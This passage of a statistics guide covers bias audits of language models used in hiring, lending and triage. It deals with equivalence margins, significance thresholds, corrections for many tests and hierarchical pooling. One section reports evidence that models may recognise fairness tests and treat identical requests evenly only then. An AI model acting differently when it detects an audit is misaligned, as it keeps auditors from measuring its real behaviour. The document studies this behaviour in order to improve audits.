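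The researchers decided to collect the extra sets after seeing the first result, which gave them two chances to get a significant result. They disclosed this, and it probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the p-value of 0.013 is also below 0.025, half the usual threshold.

| Black–White gap | Standard error | Equivalence bound | Margin | Published gap excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, ranking, first 150 sets | 0.090 | 0.174 | 0.067 | no |
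| Hiring, ranking, all 750 sets | 0.027 | 0.052 | 0.067 | yes |
| Lending, ranking | 0.047 | at least 0.077 | 0.067 | no |
| Triage, ranking | 0.083 | at least 0.137 | 0.067 | no |
| Hiring, rating | 0.023 | 0.084 | 0.090 | yes |
| Lending, rating | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.090 | yes |
| Triage, rating | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.090 | yes |

The lending and triage rankings could not have passed, because even with an estimated gap of exactly zero, the bound would have been 1.645 standard errors, which is more than 0.067 in both fields. A penalty of the published size could exist in either field, and the audit would probably have missed it.

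The exclusion in hiring also has limits. The margin is based on a penalty against Asian claimants, while the test compares Black and White applicants. The analysis of the 750 sets also treats the names as fixed. For rankings in the additional sets, a model that allowed for variation between names gave an interval five times wider. The researchers rejected that model because it couldn't separate the names from race. Elsewhere, they found that leaving out any one name hardly changed the results, which suggests that individual names mattered little.

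The size of a published effect is a reasonable margin for testing whether an earlier finding holds elsewhere, but smaller gaps may still matter. An audit that aims to show a system is fair enough to use should set the margin at the smallest gap that would matter to applicants.

With yes-or-no pairs, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about

n = 8.6ψ / d²

pairs, where d is the margin, ψ is the share of discordant pairs, and the true gap is zero. With 5.8% discordant and a 2-point margin, that is about 1,240 pairs, slightly more than the 1,140 needed to detect a 2-point gap. If the true gap is 1 point, about 3,600 pairs are necessary, because the auditor has to distinguish 1 point from 2.

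### When "not significant" means "no gap"

A non-significant result supports a claim of "no gap" only if the auditor reports either an equivalence bound or the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected. Otherwise the test may have been too small to detect a gap. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found this problem in research on shrinking AI models, where a loss of accuracy was often non-significant only because there was too little data.

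The 9 to 3 split from the first section, an estimated gap of 3 points across 200 pairs, was not significant. The gap's 90% interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points, so the auditor can rule out only gaps above 5.8 points. After the test, this upper bound is a better figure to report than the minimum detectable gap, which was 4.8 points for a test of this size, because the bound also uses the result.

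In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b each had a non-significant gap of 0.16 points in favour of Black names. The equivalence bounds are 0.37 points for Llama and 0.53 for GPT-oss, which had more discordant pairs. Both models would pass an equivalence test with a 1-point margin, which is good evidence that any overall gap was small for the names and prompt tested.

Significance and equivalence answer separate questions, so all four combinations can occur:

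| Different from zero? | Inside the margin? | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | hiring rankings, 750 sets | any gap is smaller than the margin |
| no | no | hiring rankings, first 150 sets | inconclusive |
| yes | yes | hiring ratings, before correction | a gap probably exists but is smaller than the margin |
| yes | no | GPT-3.5-turbo, with a 1-point margin | a gap exists and is too large to dismiss |

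An auditor who didn't choose a margin beforehand can still report the bound. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this to avoid relying on a margin its researchers picked themselves. It had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns against calling such a result equivalence. The bound shows which effects the data rule out, but not whether the remaining ones are small enough to ignore. One of the paper's results could exclude only effects above 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper classes that result as inconclusive.

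### What controls cannot fix

Controls can't make a model behave normally if it recognises the audit. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests were identical except for names that signalled different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so in 2% of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Models may have recognised the first version as a fairness test, or they may have split the money equally because the requests were the same. Planting a disparity in the answers can't show whether a model recognised the test, because the disparity is added after the model has responded.

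Recognition is also difficult to measure. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier requests and asked what each was for. Given a list of options that included a fairness test, models chose it for 70% of the sets with profiles of different quality and names from different racial groups, and for 74% of the placebo sets, which made no comparison between groups. When models answered in their own words, the figures were 2% and 5%. They described sets of identical profiles as fairness tests 89% of the time, even when only a hobby or neighbourhood varied, but never described a single profile that way. An audit that submits one document per call is therefore much harder for models to recognise than one that shows the copies together.

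Names also signal more than race. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers about the 30 names in their benchmark. The volunteers always identified the intended racial group, but 56% of their ratings for Black names indicated lower social status, compared with none for White names. They judged 95% of Hispanic names to belong to someone born abroad, and found Black names less familiar than White ones. A placebo swap between two White names of similar status would not detect an effect of class. An auditor could swap White names that suggest different classes to measure how strongly the system reacts to class when race stays the same.

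## Setting the significance threshold and correcting for many tests

Before running an audit, the auditor has to decide how small a p-value must be to count as significant, and whether to make that threshold stricter because the audit contains many tests. Both decisions affect the share of significant tests, even if the system stays the same. A threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 would have removed two models from Gao and colleagues' significant results, lowering the share from 71% to 57%. A standard correction for 14 tests removes the same two models.

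### Where 0.05 comes from

The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the 0.05 threshold in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925). The threshold corresponds to a result about two standard errors from zero. Fisher recommended it as a convenient limit and did not derive it from the consequences of errors.

In *Redefine Statistical Significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2018) proposed a threshold of 0.005 for new discoveries and the label "suggestive" for results between 0.005 and 0.05. They argued mainly that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. By their calculations, data with that p-value are only about 2.5 to 3.4 times as likely when there is a real effect as when there is none, compared with 14 to 26 times for a p-value of 0.005. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more data for the same power. For example, an audit would need about 1,930 pairs instead of 1,140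 to detect a 2-point gap when 5.8% of pairs are discordant.

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) replied in *Justify Your Alpha* that no single threshold suits all research. They want researchers to choose one for each study and give their reasons, which can include how serious each kind of error would be.

In an audit, a false positive may lead an employer to drop a fair system. A missed gap leaves one group at a disadvantage in every later application. Suppose a 2-point gap and no gap are equally likely beforehand. The auditor can then look for the threshold that minimises

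(cost of a false positive) × threshold + (cost of a miss) × (1 − power)

With 5.8% of pairs discordant, the best thresholds are:

| Pairs | False positive costs four times as much | Equal costs | Miss costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,140 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

With 1,140 pairs, a threshold of 0.05 is the best choice if a false positive is a little over twice as bad as a miss. With 5,000 pairs, it is best only if a miss is hundreds of times as bad as a false positive. Few auditors could say exactly how much worse one error is than the other, but the threshold should fall as the sample grows, and 0.05 is hard to defend in an audit with tens of thousands of pairs per test.

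### The smallest gap that matters

Even with a stricter threshold, the auditor still has to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) had five models write more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The prompts used 300 first names from six groups and left the decision to the model. The acceptance rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by only 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Yet every model had at least one group whose rate differed significantly from the average.

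The best-known standard for the size of a difference is the US four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact. All five models pass, and the lowest ratio is 0.87, for Hispanic men compared with Hispanic women in GPT-3.5's emails. An and colleagues are still concerned about such differences because they can accumulate over several stages of hiring. Two stages with a ratio of 0.87 each would give a combined ratio of about 0.75.

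Because the rule uses a ratio, the gap that breaks it depends on how many applicants the system accepts:

| Selection rate of the most-selected group | Gap needed to break the rule |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 2 points |
| 25% | more than 5 points |
| 50% | more than 10 points |
| 90% | more than 18 points |

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants in the audit by Gao and colleagues, so its 2.12-point gap gives a ratio of Black to White acceptance rates of about 0.98. The gap in the original callback experiment was only about one point larger, but the ratio was 0.67 because employers called back so few people. The rule's result also depends on whether it compares acceptances or rejections. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 10% of Black names and 8% of White names, so a Black name was about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

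The usual practice is to pair the four-fifths rule with a significance test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count adverse impact only if the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8 and the difference between them is at least 1.96 standard errors. If an employer selects 10 of 20 White applicants and 7 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, but the difference is only 0.96 standard errors and could easily be chance. If another employer selects 50% of 10,000 White applicants and 48% of 10,000 Black applicants, the difference is 2.8 standard errors, but the ratio is 0.96. Neither case counts as adverse impact under this definition. Both calculations compare separate groups of people, whereas a name-swap audit has paired data and should use McNemar's test for the significance condition.

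### The federal guidelines and New York City's law in late 2026

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office objected that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent.

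According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the agency had not issued a final rule when the article appeared. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, notes that the agenda states the agency's plans and doesn't change existing law. An auditor citing the guidelines should check whether they are still in force.

Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the law they interpret. Congress wrote liability for unjustified unequal effects into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and the EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its agenda that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Other federal agencies could also keep using the guidelines. The courts may change more than the agency can, because a case on liability for unequal effects is on its way to the Supreme Court,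 and Law360's *Employment Authority* expects it could affect employment law.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to publish a yearly audit by an independent auditor. The city's rules call for impact ratios by sex and race but set no pass mark and require no significance test. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the official worked example because it appears to merge applicants for different positions and even different employers. If one tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the merged ratio could be a perfect 1.0. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether it covers them.

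### How false positives add up

As mentioned earlier, 27 tests of an even-handed system give 1.35 false positives on average at a threshold of 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^27 = 0.75

and the chance of three or more is 15%. An auditor who publishes only the most striking occupation will therefore have something to publish three times out of four, even though the system is fair. With 100 tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%.

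If the tests share names or résumés, the average number of false positives is still 1.35, but they tend to occur together, so fewer audits have any false positives and more have several. Exact McNemar tests on few discordant pairs produce fewer false positives than these figures, because their true error rate is usually well below 5%.

Corrections for this problem apply to a family of tests, so the auditor must decide which tests to group. A workable rule is to group tests if a significant result in any of them would support the same claim. If the report will claim that a model treats racial groups unequally in some occupations, all the race tests form one family. The gender tests can form another, as long as no headline claim combines the two. Placebo tests belong in neither family, because they check the audit method rather than the AI system. The auditor should define the families before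 seeing the results, to avoid choosing the grouping that gives a preferred answer.

### Four corrections applied to one list

Suppose an audit of one model covers eight occupations and produces the p-values in the first column below, six of which are under 0.05. The other columns give the threshold for each p-value under four common corrections, and the last row gives the number of significant tests.

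| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0023 |
| 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
| 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 0.0069 |
| 0.026 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
| 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 0.0115 |
| 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
| 0.20 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.0161 |
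| 0.62 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |
| Significant tests | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with eight tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/8 = 0.00625 for each test. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent.

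Holm's procedure (1979) gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's correction and can yield more significant results, never fewer, so the main advantage of Bonferroni's is simplicity. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here the third p-value, 0.008, passes (0.05/6 = 0.0083) and the fourth, 0.026, fails (0.05/5 = 0.01), so three tests are significant. The threshold can rise at each step because each rejected null hypothesis leaves fewer that could still produce a false positive.

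The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant tests. The auditor starts with the largest p-value and moves to smaller ones until one is at or below its threshold, which is its rank (counting from the smallest) times 0.05/8. The first to pass is 0.030, which ranks fifth. That test and all those with smaller p-values are significant, including the one at 0.026, even though it exceeds its own threshold of 0.025.

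With eight tests, a cut-off of 0.030 would produce at most 8 × 0.030 = 0.24 false positives on average. Five tests pass that cut-off, so the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.24/5 = 4.8%. Raising the cut-off to 0.041 would add a sixth test but increase the estimate to 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit. That limit applies to the average over many audits, and the actual share in any one audit may be higher.

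The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version (2001) covers every form of dependence. It divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 = 2.72 for 8 tests, or by 3.89 for 27, which often makes it stricter than Holm's procedure. It is most useful for comparisons that share a group. For example, if a model's Black names do unusually well by chance, the gap between White and Black names shrinks while the gap between Black and Hispanic names grows, so the two tests are negatively dependent.

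The auditor could report that 75%, 63%, 38% or 25% of the tests were significant, depending on the correction. Auditors who publish such a percentage should therefore name the correction they used, if any.

The choice of family affects the procedures differently. Suppose the auditor adds eight tests that are certain to be significant, such as tests on a model already known to be biased. Bonferroni's threshold falls to 0.0031, and only one of the original eight tests passes. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the p-value of 0.041 moves to 14th of 16, where its threshold is 0.044, so six of the original eight pass. An auditor using Benjamini–Hochberg can therefore make weak results significant by putting them in the same family as strong ones.

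### What correction costs small tests

Under Bonferroni's correction for 27 tests, the threshold is 0.05/27 = 0.00185. If all discordant pairs favour the White name, significance requires at least eleven of them under the exact McNemar test, since ten give p = 2 × (1/2)^10 = 0.00195 and eleven give 0.00098. The mid-p test requires at least ten.

The correction also reduces the power of larger tests. With 1,140 pairs, 5.8% of them discordant, the power to detect a 2-point gap falls from 80% to 38%. If every occupation had such a gap, the expected number of significant tests would fall from 21.6 to about 10. Restoring 80% power would take about twice as many pairs per test, or 2,260.

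Benjamini–Hochberg reduces power much less if gaps are common. With a 2-point gap in all 27 occupations, each test would have about 77% power. If only three occupations had a gap, power would be about 45%, because there would be few small p-values to relax the thresholds. This helps explain a result in the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, where the rating advantage for Black loan applicants had an uncorrected p-value of about 0.002. With 36 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0014 to count as significant, unless others are small as well.

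*Cited but Not Consulted*, the audit that replaced legal authorities instead of names, shows how few results may remain significant after correction in a study of only 30 cases. Of the 15 comparisons between models for each court, two were significant at 0.05 for the European Court of Human Rights and five for the US Supreme Court. Only one of these seven passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, with all 12 of its discordant cases going the same way. In another, all nine discordant cases went the same way, but the p-value of 0.0039 was too large.

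Applying the other corrections to the published Supreme Court results gives one significant comparison under Holm, three under Benjamini–Hochberg and one under Benjamini–Yekutieli. Each model appears in five of the 15 comparisons, so some comparisons are negatively dependent and the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee may not hold. The researchers describe most of their model rankings as statistically indistinguishable, which is the right conclusion from 30 cases.

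The more tests a correction covers, the more power each test loses. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a workplace survey in the role of 100 real employees. They then changed each employee's stated gender, job role or education and asked again. Without correction, a test with 100 pairs had 80% power to detect a shift of 0.28 standard deviations of the paired differences. At the strictest step of the Holm correction, the detectable shift rose to 0.50. Detecting a shift of 0.28 at that step would take about 320 employees.

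The corrected threshold was 0.000032, which corresponds to a family of more than 1,500 tests. Each model had only 36 tests, from three changes and 12 survey scales. Correcting for each model's tests separately would have made the detectable shift about 0.40. The choice of family mattered for gender, where the average shift across models was 0.17 and the largest for any model was 0.40. Job role shifts averaged 1.07, so most were detectable either way.

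### Real applicants before and after correction

Bommasani and colleagues studied real applicants instead of name swaps. They used data from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms recommended or rejected applicants based on how they played a set of online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. With all positions combined, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

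The researchers then tested each position separately, if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if it met both conditions, a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction:

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
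| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Correction removes two fifths of the positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants and nearly nine tenths of those flagged for Hispanic applicants. The evidence for each removed position was too weak once the number of tests was taken into account, but those positions may still be unfair. These percentages also give a position with 30 applicants the same weight as one with thousands. The share of applications is a better guide to how many people were affected. The 10.6% of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.9% of all Black applications.

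Even the corrected figures are probably somewhat too high, because the test compares each group with whichever group had the highest rate for that position, and the highest of several rates is partly due to chance. With four equally large groups and no real differences, a given group would fall at least 1.96 standard errors below the highest about 6% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the comparison group were chosen in advance. Requiring a ratio below 0.8 offsets some of this.

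A name-swap audit tests a narrower question than this study, which measured actual recommendation rates for applicants of different races. These applicants may have played the games differently, so unequal rates don't show that the algorithms would have treated identical applicants differently.

### Supporting a claim about how many tests show bias

An auditor may want to claim that a system favours White names in at least three of eight occupations. Six p-values below 0.05 don't establish this, because some may be false positives. Benjamini and Heller (2008) developed partial conjunction tests for such claims. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) recommends these tests for comparing two language-processing programs on many datasets.

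To support the claim that at least u of n tests have a real gap, the auditor sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and asks whether any of the rest reflects a real gap. Even if all the results set aside are real, the claim needs at least one more. The version based on Bonferroni's correction multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining:

p = (n − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value)

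Another version uses Fisher's method for combining p-values. It adds up the natural logarithms of the k remaining p-values, multiplies the total by −2, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For the list of eight:

| Claim | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 8 | 8 × 0.001 = 0.008 | 0.0000007 |
| At least 2 of 8 | 7 × 0.004 = 0.028 | 0.00003 |
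| At least 3 of 8 | 6 × 0.008 = 0.048 | 0.0006 |
| At least 4 of 8 | 5 × 0.026 = 0.130 | 0.006 |
| At least 5 of 8 | not reached | 0.025 |
| At least 6 of 8 | not reached | 0.10 |

The auditor works down the column and stops at the first p-value above 0.05. The Bonferroni version supports claiming an effect in at least three occupations, and the Fisher version in at least five. In either case, the chance of claiming too many is at most 5% if the version's assumptions hold. The Fisher version gives a higher count because several moderately small p-values can add up to strong evidence, but it requires independent tests. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 tests with no real effects, about two thirds of them correlated. The Fisher version led to a claim of at least one effect in 23% of the simulations, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni version. An audit that reuses its names in every test should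 use the Bonferroni version.

Fisher's method, as ordinarily used, corresponds only to the first row. It tests whether there is a gap anywhere, so a single extreme result can make it significant. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2016) gives an example with five p-values, one of 10^−200 and the others between 0.4 and 0.7. Fisher's method gives this set a smaller combined p-value than it gives five p-values between 10^−10 and 10^−6. In an audit, the first set would mean overwhelming evidence of bias in one occupation and no sign of it in the other four. The Fisher version of the partial conjunction test gives a p-value of 0.76 for the claim that at least two of the five occupations have a gap.

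The partial conjunction test measures how widespread the gaps are, not how large. When testing for "at least four" gaps among five p-values, the Fisher version ignores the three smallest. In another of Wang and Owen's examples, it gives 0.164 for four p-values of 0.048 and one of 0.8, and 0.166 for three p-values of 10^−100, one of 0.049 and one of 0.8. The first set is therefore slightly better evidence for "at least four".

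Dror and colleagues applied their method to two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages. Eleven differences had p-values of 0.05 or less, and the Bonferroni version of the method supported a difference in at least six languages. This does not show that the first program was better in at least six, although the paper presents it that way. The second program was more accurate in three of the six languages that Holm's procedure picked out (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian).

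Two-sided p-values are small whichever group the system favours. An auditor who uses them to claim that a system favours White names in at least u occupations could therefore count results favouring the other group as evidence. The auditor should first convert them to one-sided p-values, by halving the p-value where White names did better and using 1 minus half the p-value where they did worse.

### Whether to correct at all

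Some statisticians oppose routine correction. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that correction guards against the possibility that chance explains every result, which researchers rarely have reason to believe. He also argued that correction makes researchers miss more real effects. It also seems odd for the evidence about accountants to depend on whether the auditor tested designers too.

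Correction can also favour the company being audited. A p-value of 0.004 is significant after Bonferroni correction for eight tests, but not for 100. A vendor that commissions its own audit could therefore make bias in one occupation harder to detect by adding dozens of tests in which nobody expected a problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that uncorrected results may matter as much as corrected ones for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate only the employers whose positions show adverse impact.

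Testing designers doesn't change the evidence about accountants, but picking accountants out of 27 occupations because of their result does. An agency that investigates the worst-looking positions selects in this way, so some of the cases it opens will be due to chance. That may be acceptable if the agency collects more data next, but not if it makes a public accusation. The vendor's tactic fails if the auditor chooses the families of tests in advance and publishes every uncorrected p-value, since a critic can then apply the correction to a more sensible family.

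Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. A single overall test chosen before the audit needs no correction. If the report names particular occupations as biased, Holm's procedure is appropriate because any of those findings could be false. If the auditor will retest the occupations that stand out with new pairs, Benjamini–Hochberg is appropriate because it misses fewer real gaps than Holm's procedure, and the retest should catch most of the false positives. A hierarchical model, covered in the next section, is an alternative that shrinks extreme estimates towards the average instead of making the threshold stricter.

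## Estimating how large and how common the bias is

An auditor can replace the count of significant tests with each test's gap and its confidence interval, the average gap across all tests, and an estimate of how much the true gaps vary between tests.

### The pooled gap

Take 27 independent tests with 500 pairs each, a true gap of 2 points in every test, and 5.8% of pairs discordant. The standard error of one test's gap is

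√(0.058 − 0.02²) / √500 = 0.0107

or 1.07 points, so its 95% interval extends 2.1 points on either side of the estimate. On average, only 12.4 of the 27 tests are significant. Averaging the 27 gaps divides the standard error by √27, which reduces it to 0.21 points. The pooled estimate will be close to 2 points, with an interval of about 1.6 to 2.4. From the same 13,500 pairs, one auditor could report that fewer than half of the tests found bias, and another that the system favours White names by about 2 points.

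When tests differ in size, researchers usually weight each gap by 1 divided by its squared standard error. This works badly for small tests of yes-or-no decisions, because the estimated standard error depends on how many discordant pairs happen to occur. A test with none would have a standard error of zero and an infinite weight. Weighting by the number of pairs is safer, and gives the same result as pooling the pairs from all the tests and calculating one gap. If the true gaps differ, this estimates the average gap across pairs, while equal weights estimate the average gap across occupations.

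### How much the true gaps differ

Observed gaps vary partly by chance, so they are more spread out than the true gaps. A heterogeneity test checks whether chance could explain all of the variation:

Q = Σ (gap − pooled gap)² / (standard error)²

If all 27 true gaps are equal, Q averages 26 and exceeds 38.9 only 5% of the time. If the observed gaps average 2 points, as before, but have a standard deviation of 1.84 points, Q is 26 × 1.84² / 1.07² = 77, which is very strong evidence that the true gaps differ.

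The between-test standard deviation, τ (tau), measures by how much. Its square is the variance of the observed gaps minus the part due to chance:

τ² = 1.84² − 1.07² = 2.24, so τ = 1.5 points

If the 27 occupations are a sample of all occupations, the pooled gap now has a standard error of 1.84/√27 = 0.35 points and an interval of 1.3 to 2.7. That interval is for the average. A prediction interval gives a range for the true gap in one new occupation of the same kind:

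2 ± 2.06 × √(1.5² + 0.35²) = −1.2 to 5.2 points

The system favours White names by 2 points on average, but if the true gaps follow a bell curve, it favours Black names in about 9% of occupations.

A non-significant Q doesn't show that the gaps are equal. With 27 tests of this size, the heterogeneity test has 80% power when τ is 1.05 points but only 20% when it is 0.5. The auditor should therefore report τ whether or not Q is significant.

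Gaps in opposite directions can also offset each other in a pooled average. Averaging the 14 race gaps that Gao and colleagues found gives 0.58 points in favour of Black names. The 95% interval runs from 1.21 points in favour of Black names to 0.05 in favour of White names, so the average is not significantly different from zero, even though ten of the 14 models had significant gaps. The between-model standard deviation is 1.07 points, and the prediction interval for another model runs from 3.0 points in favour of Black names to 1.8 in favour of White names. Much of the spread comes from GPT-3.5-turbo. Without it, the average is 0.79 points in favour of Black names, with an interval of 0.31 to 1.27.

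### Partial pooling

The auditor still needs an estimate for each occupation. Using only that occupation's 500 pairs gives a noisy figure, and using the pooled gap for every occupation ignores real differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that the true gaps come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the tests, and moves each estimate towards the average:

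estimate = w × (the test's own gap) + (1 − w) × (pooled gap), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage. The table uses a pooled gap of 2 points and a standard error of 1.07.

| Observed gap | Estimate if τ = 1.5 | Estimate if τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, argue that partial pooling can replace the usual corrections for many tests. A Bonferroni correction leaves the estimates where they are and widens their intervals. Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, which shrinks the z for the difference between any two tests by a factor of

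1 / √(1 + SE²/τ²)

In the example above, the z for a difference between two occupations falls from 2.5 to 2.0 if τ is 1.5 points and to 1.1 if τ is 0.5 points. The adjustment weakens as the true differences between tests grow, whereas Bonferroni's depends only on the number of tests.

Gelman and colleagues checked this with simulations based on a study of coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test, in eight schools. Each simulation compared every school with every other, using either the separate estimates or a hierarchical model:

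| Spread of true effects | Method | Significant comparisons | Correct direction, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 SAT points | separate | 7% | 63% |
| 5 SAT points | hierarchical | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 SAT points | separate | 12% | 86% |
| 10 SAT points | hierarchical | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, the separate estimates produced at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. The hierarchical model was more reliable but produced far fewer findings. But in a comparison of average mathematics scores across US states, where the true differences were large, it detected more differences than a false discovery rate correction did.

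These results are about differences between groups. An auditor usually wants to know whether each gap differs from zero, and partial pooling moves estimates towards the average, not towards zero. Suppose the pooled gap is 2 points, τ is 0.5, and the system is fair to accountants. If the accountants' observed gap is zero, the model's estimate for them is 1.6 points, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.5. The auditor would report a bias against Black accountants because of how the system behaved in other occupations. That is reasonable if accountants are like the other occupations, but the auditor should also publish the estimate from the accountant data alone, especially if someone might act on the result for that occupation.

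The argument also depends on the model being right. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), a post on Gelman's blog, says that its calculations assume a correct prior distribution and a correct model of the data. A hierarchical model also cannot account for analyses that the auditor tried but left out. Gelman's *In one of life’s horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* (2014) admits that he now spends "lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons" and points to a later paper on how they can cause problems even when researchers fixed their hypothesis in advance.

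An auditor can fit the hierarchical model to the individual decisions by adding one term to the earlier model for names and résumés:

`decision ~ group + (1 + group | occupation) + (1 | name) + (1 + group | resume)`

The coefficient on `group` is the pooled gap, and the new term lets both the yes-rate and the gap vary by occupation.

### With only a few tests

Partial pooling needs an estimate of τ, and a few tests can't provide a precise one. In the example with 27 tests, the 95% interval for τ runs from 1.0 to 2.3 points. With five tests and the same standard deviation among the observed gaps, it would run from 0.3 to 5.2 points.

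The estimate of τ can also be exactly zero when the true gaps differ. If τ equals the standard error of each test, this happens about a quarter of the time with five tests and 2% of the time with 27. The weight w is then zero, so every test's estimate is the pooled gap, and the intervals are much too narrow. In the coaching study, the single best estimate of the spread between schools was zero. A Bayesian model avoids this problem, but with very few tests, as with very few names, its result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. An auditor with four or five tests should report each test's gap separately and not rely on an estimate of τ.

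### Thousands of very small tests

Experiments with human employers usually have the opposite problem, because they send only a few applications to each of thousands of employers. Suppose an employer receives two White and two Black applications and calls both White applicants and neither Black one. An unbiased employer that called two of the four would call both White applicants one time in six, so the p-value is 0.17. No other response is more lopsided, so no single employer's result can be significant with these four applications.

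In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) developed a way to pool the results of such tests. Suppose employers call 10% of White applicants overall. With one application to each employer, nobody can tell whether every employer calls one applicant in ten or one employer in ten calls every applicant. Sending two applications to each employer would distinguish these cases, because both applicants would get a call from 1% of employers in the first case and from 10% in the second.

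More generally, let p_W and p_B be one employer's probabilities of calling a White and a Black applicant, and let E stand for the average over employers. The share of employers that call both White applicants equals E[p_W²], and the share that call a particular White applicant and a particular Black one equals E[p_W p_B]. The variance of the gap across employers is

E[p_W²] + E[p_B²] − 2E[p_W p_B] − (E[p_W] − E[p_B])²

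The experiment measures every term, even though it can't measure either probability for any single employer. Three applications per group also give the averages of cubes, which show whether the distribution has a long tail on one side, and four give the averages of fourth powers, which show how heavy the tails are.

Kline and Walters used the method on three experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious job applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the original callback experiment. Nunley and colleagues sent applications from recent graduates for US jobs, and Arceo-Gomez and Campos-Vasquez sent applications from men and women to employers in Mexico City.

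| Experiment | Jobs | Applications per job | Average gap (points) | Standard deviation of gap | Jobs that discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 1,112 | 4 | 3.1, favouring White names | 8.2 | at least 13% |
| Nunley and colleagues | 2,305 | 4 | 2.6, favouring White names | 10.2 | at least 17% |
| Arceo-Gomez and Campos-Vasquez | 799 | 8 | 3.3, favouring women | 17.8 | at least 14% against men, 6% against women |

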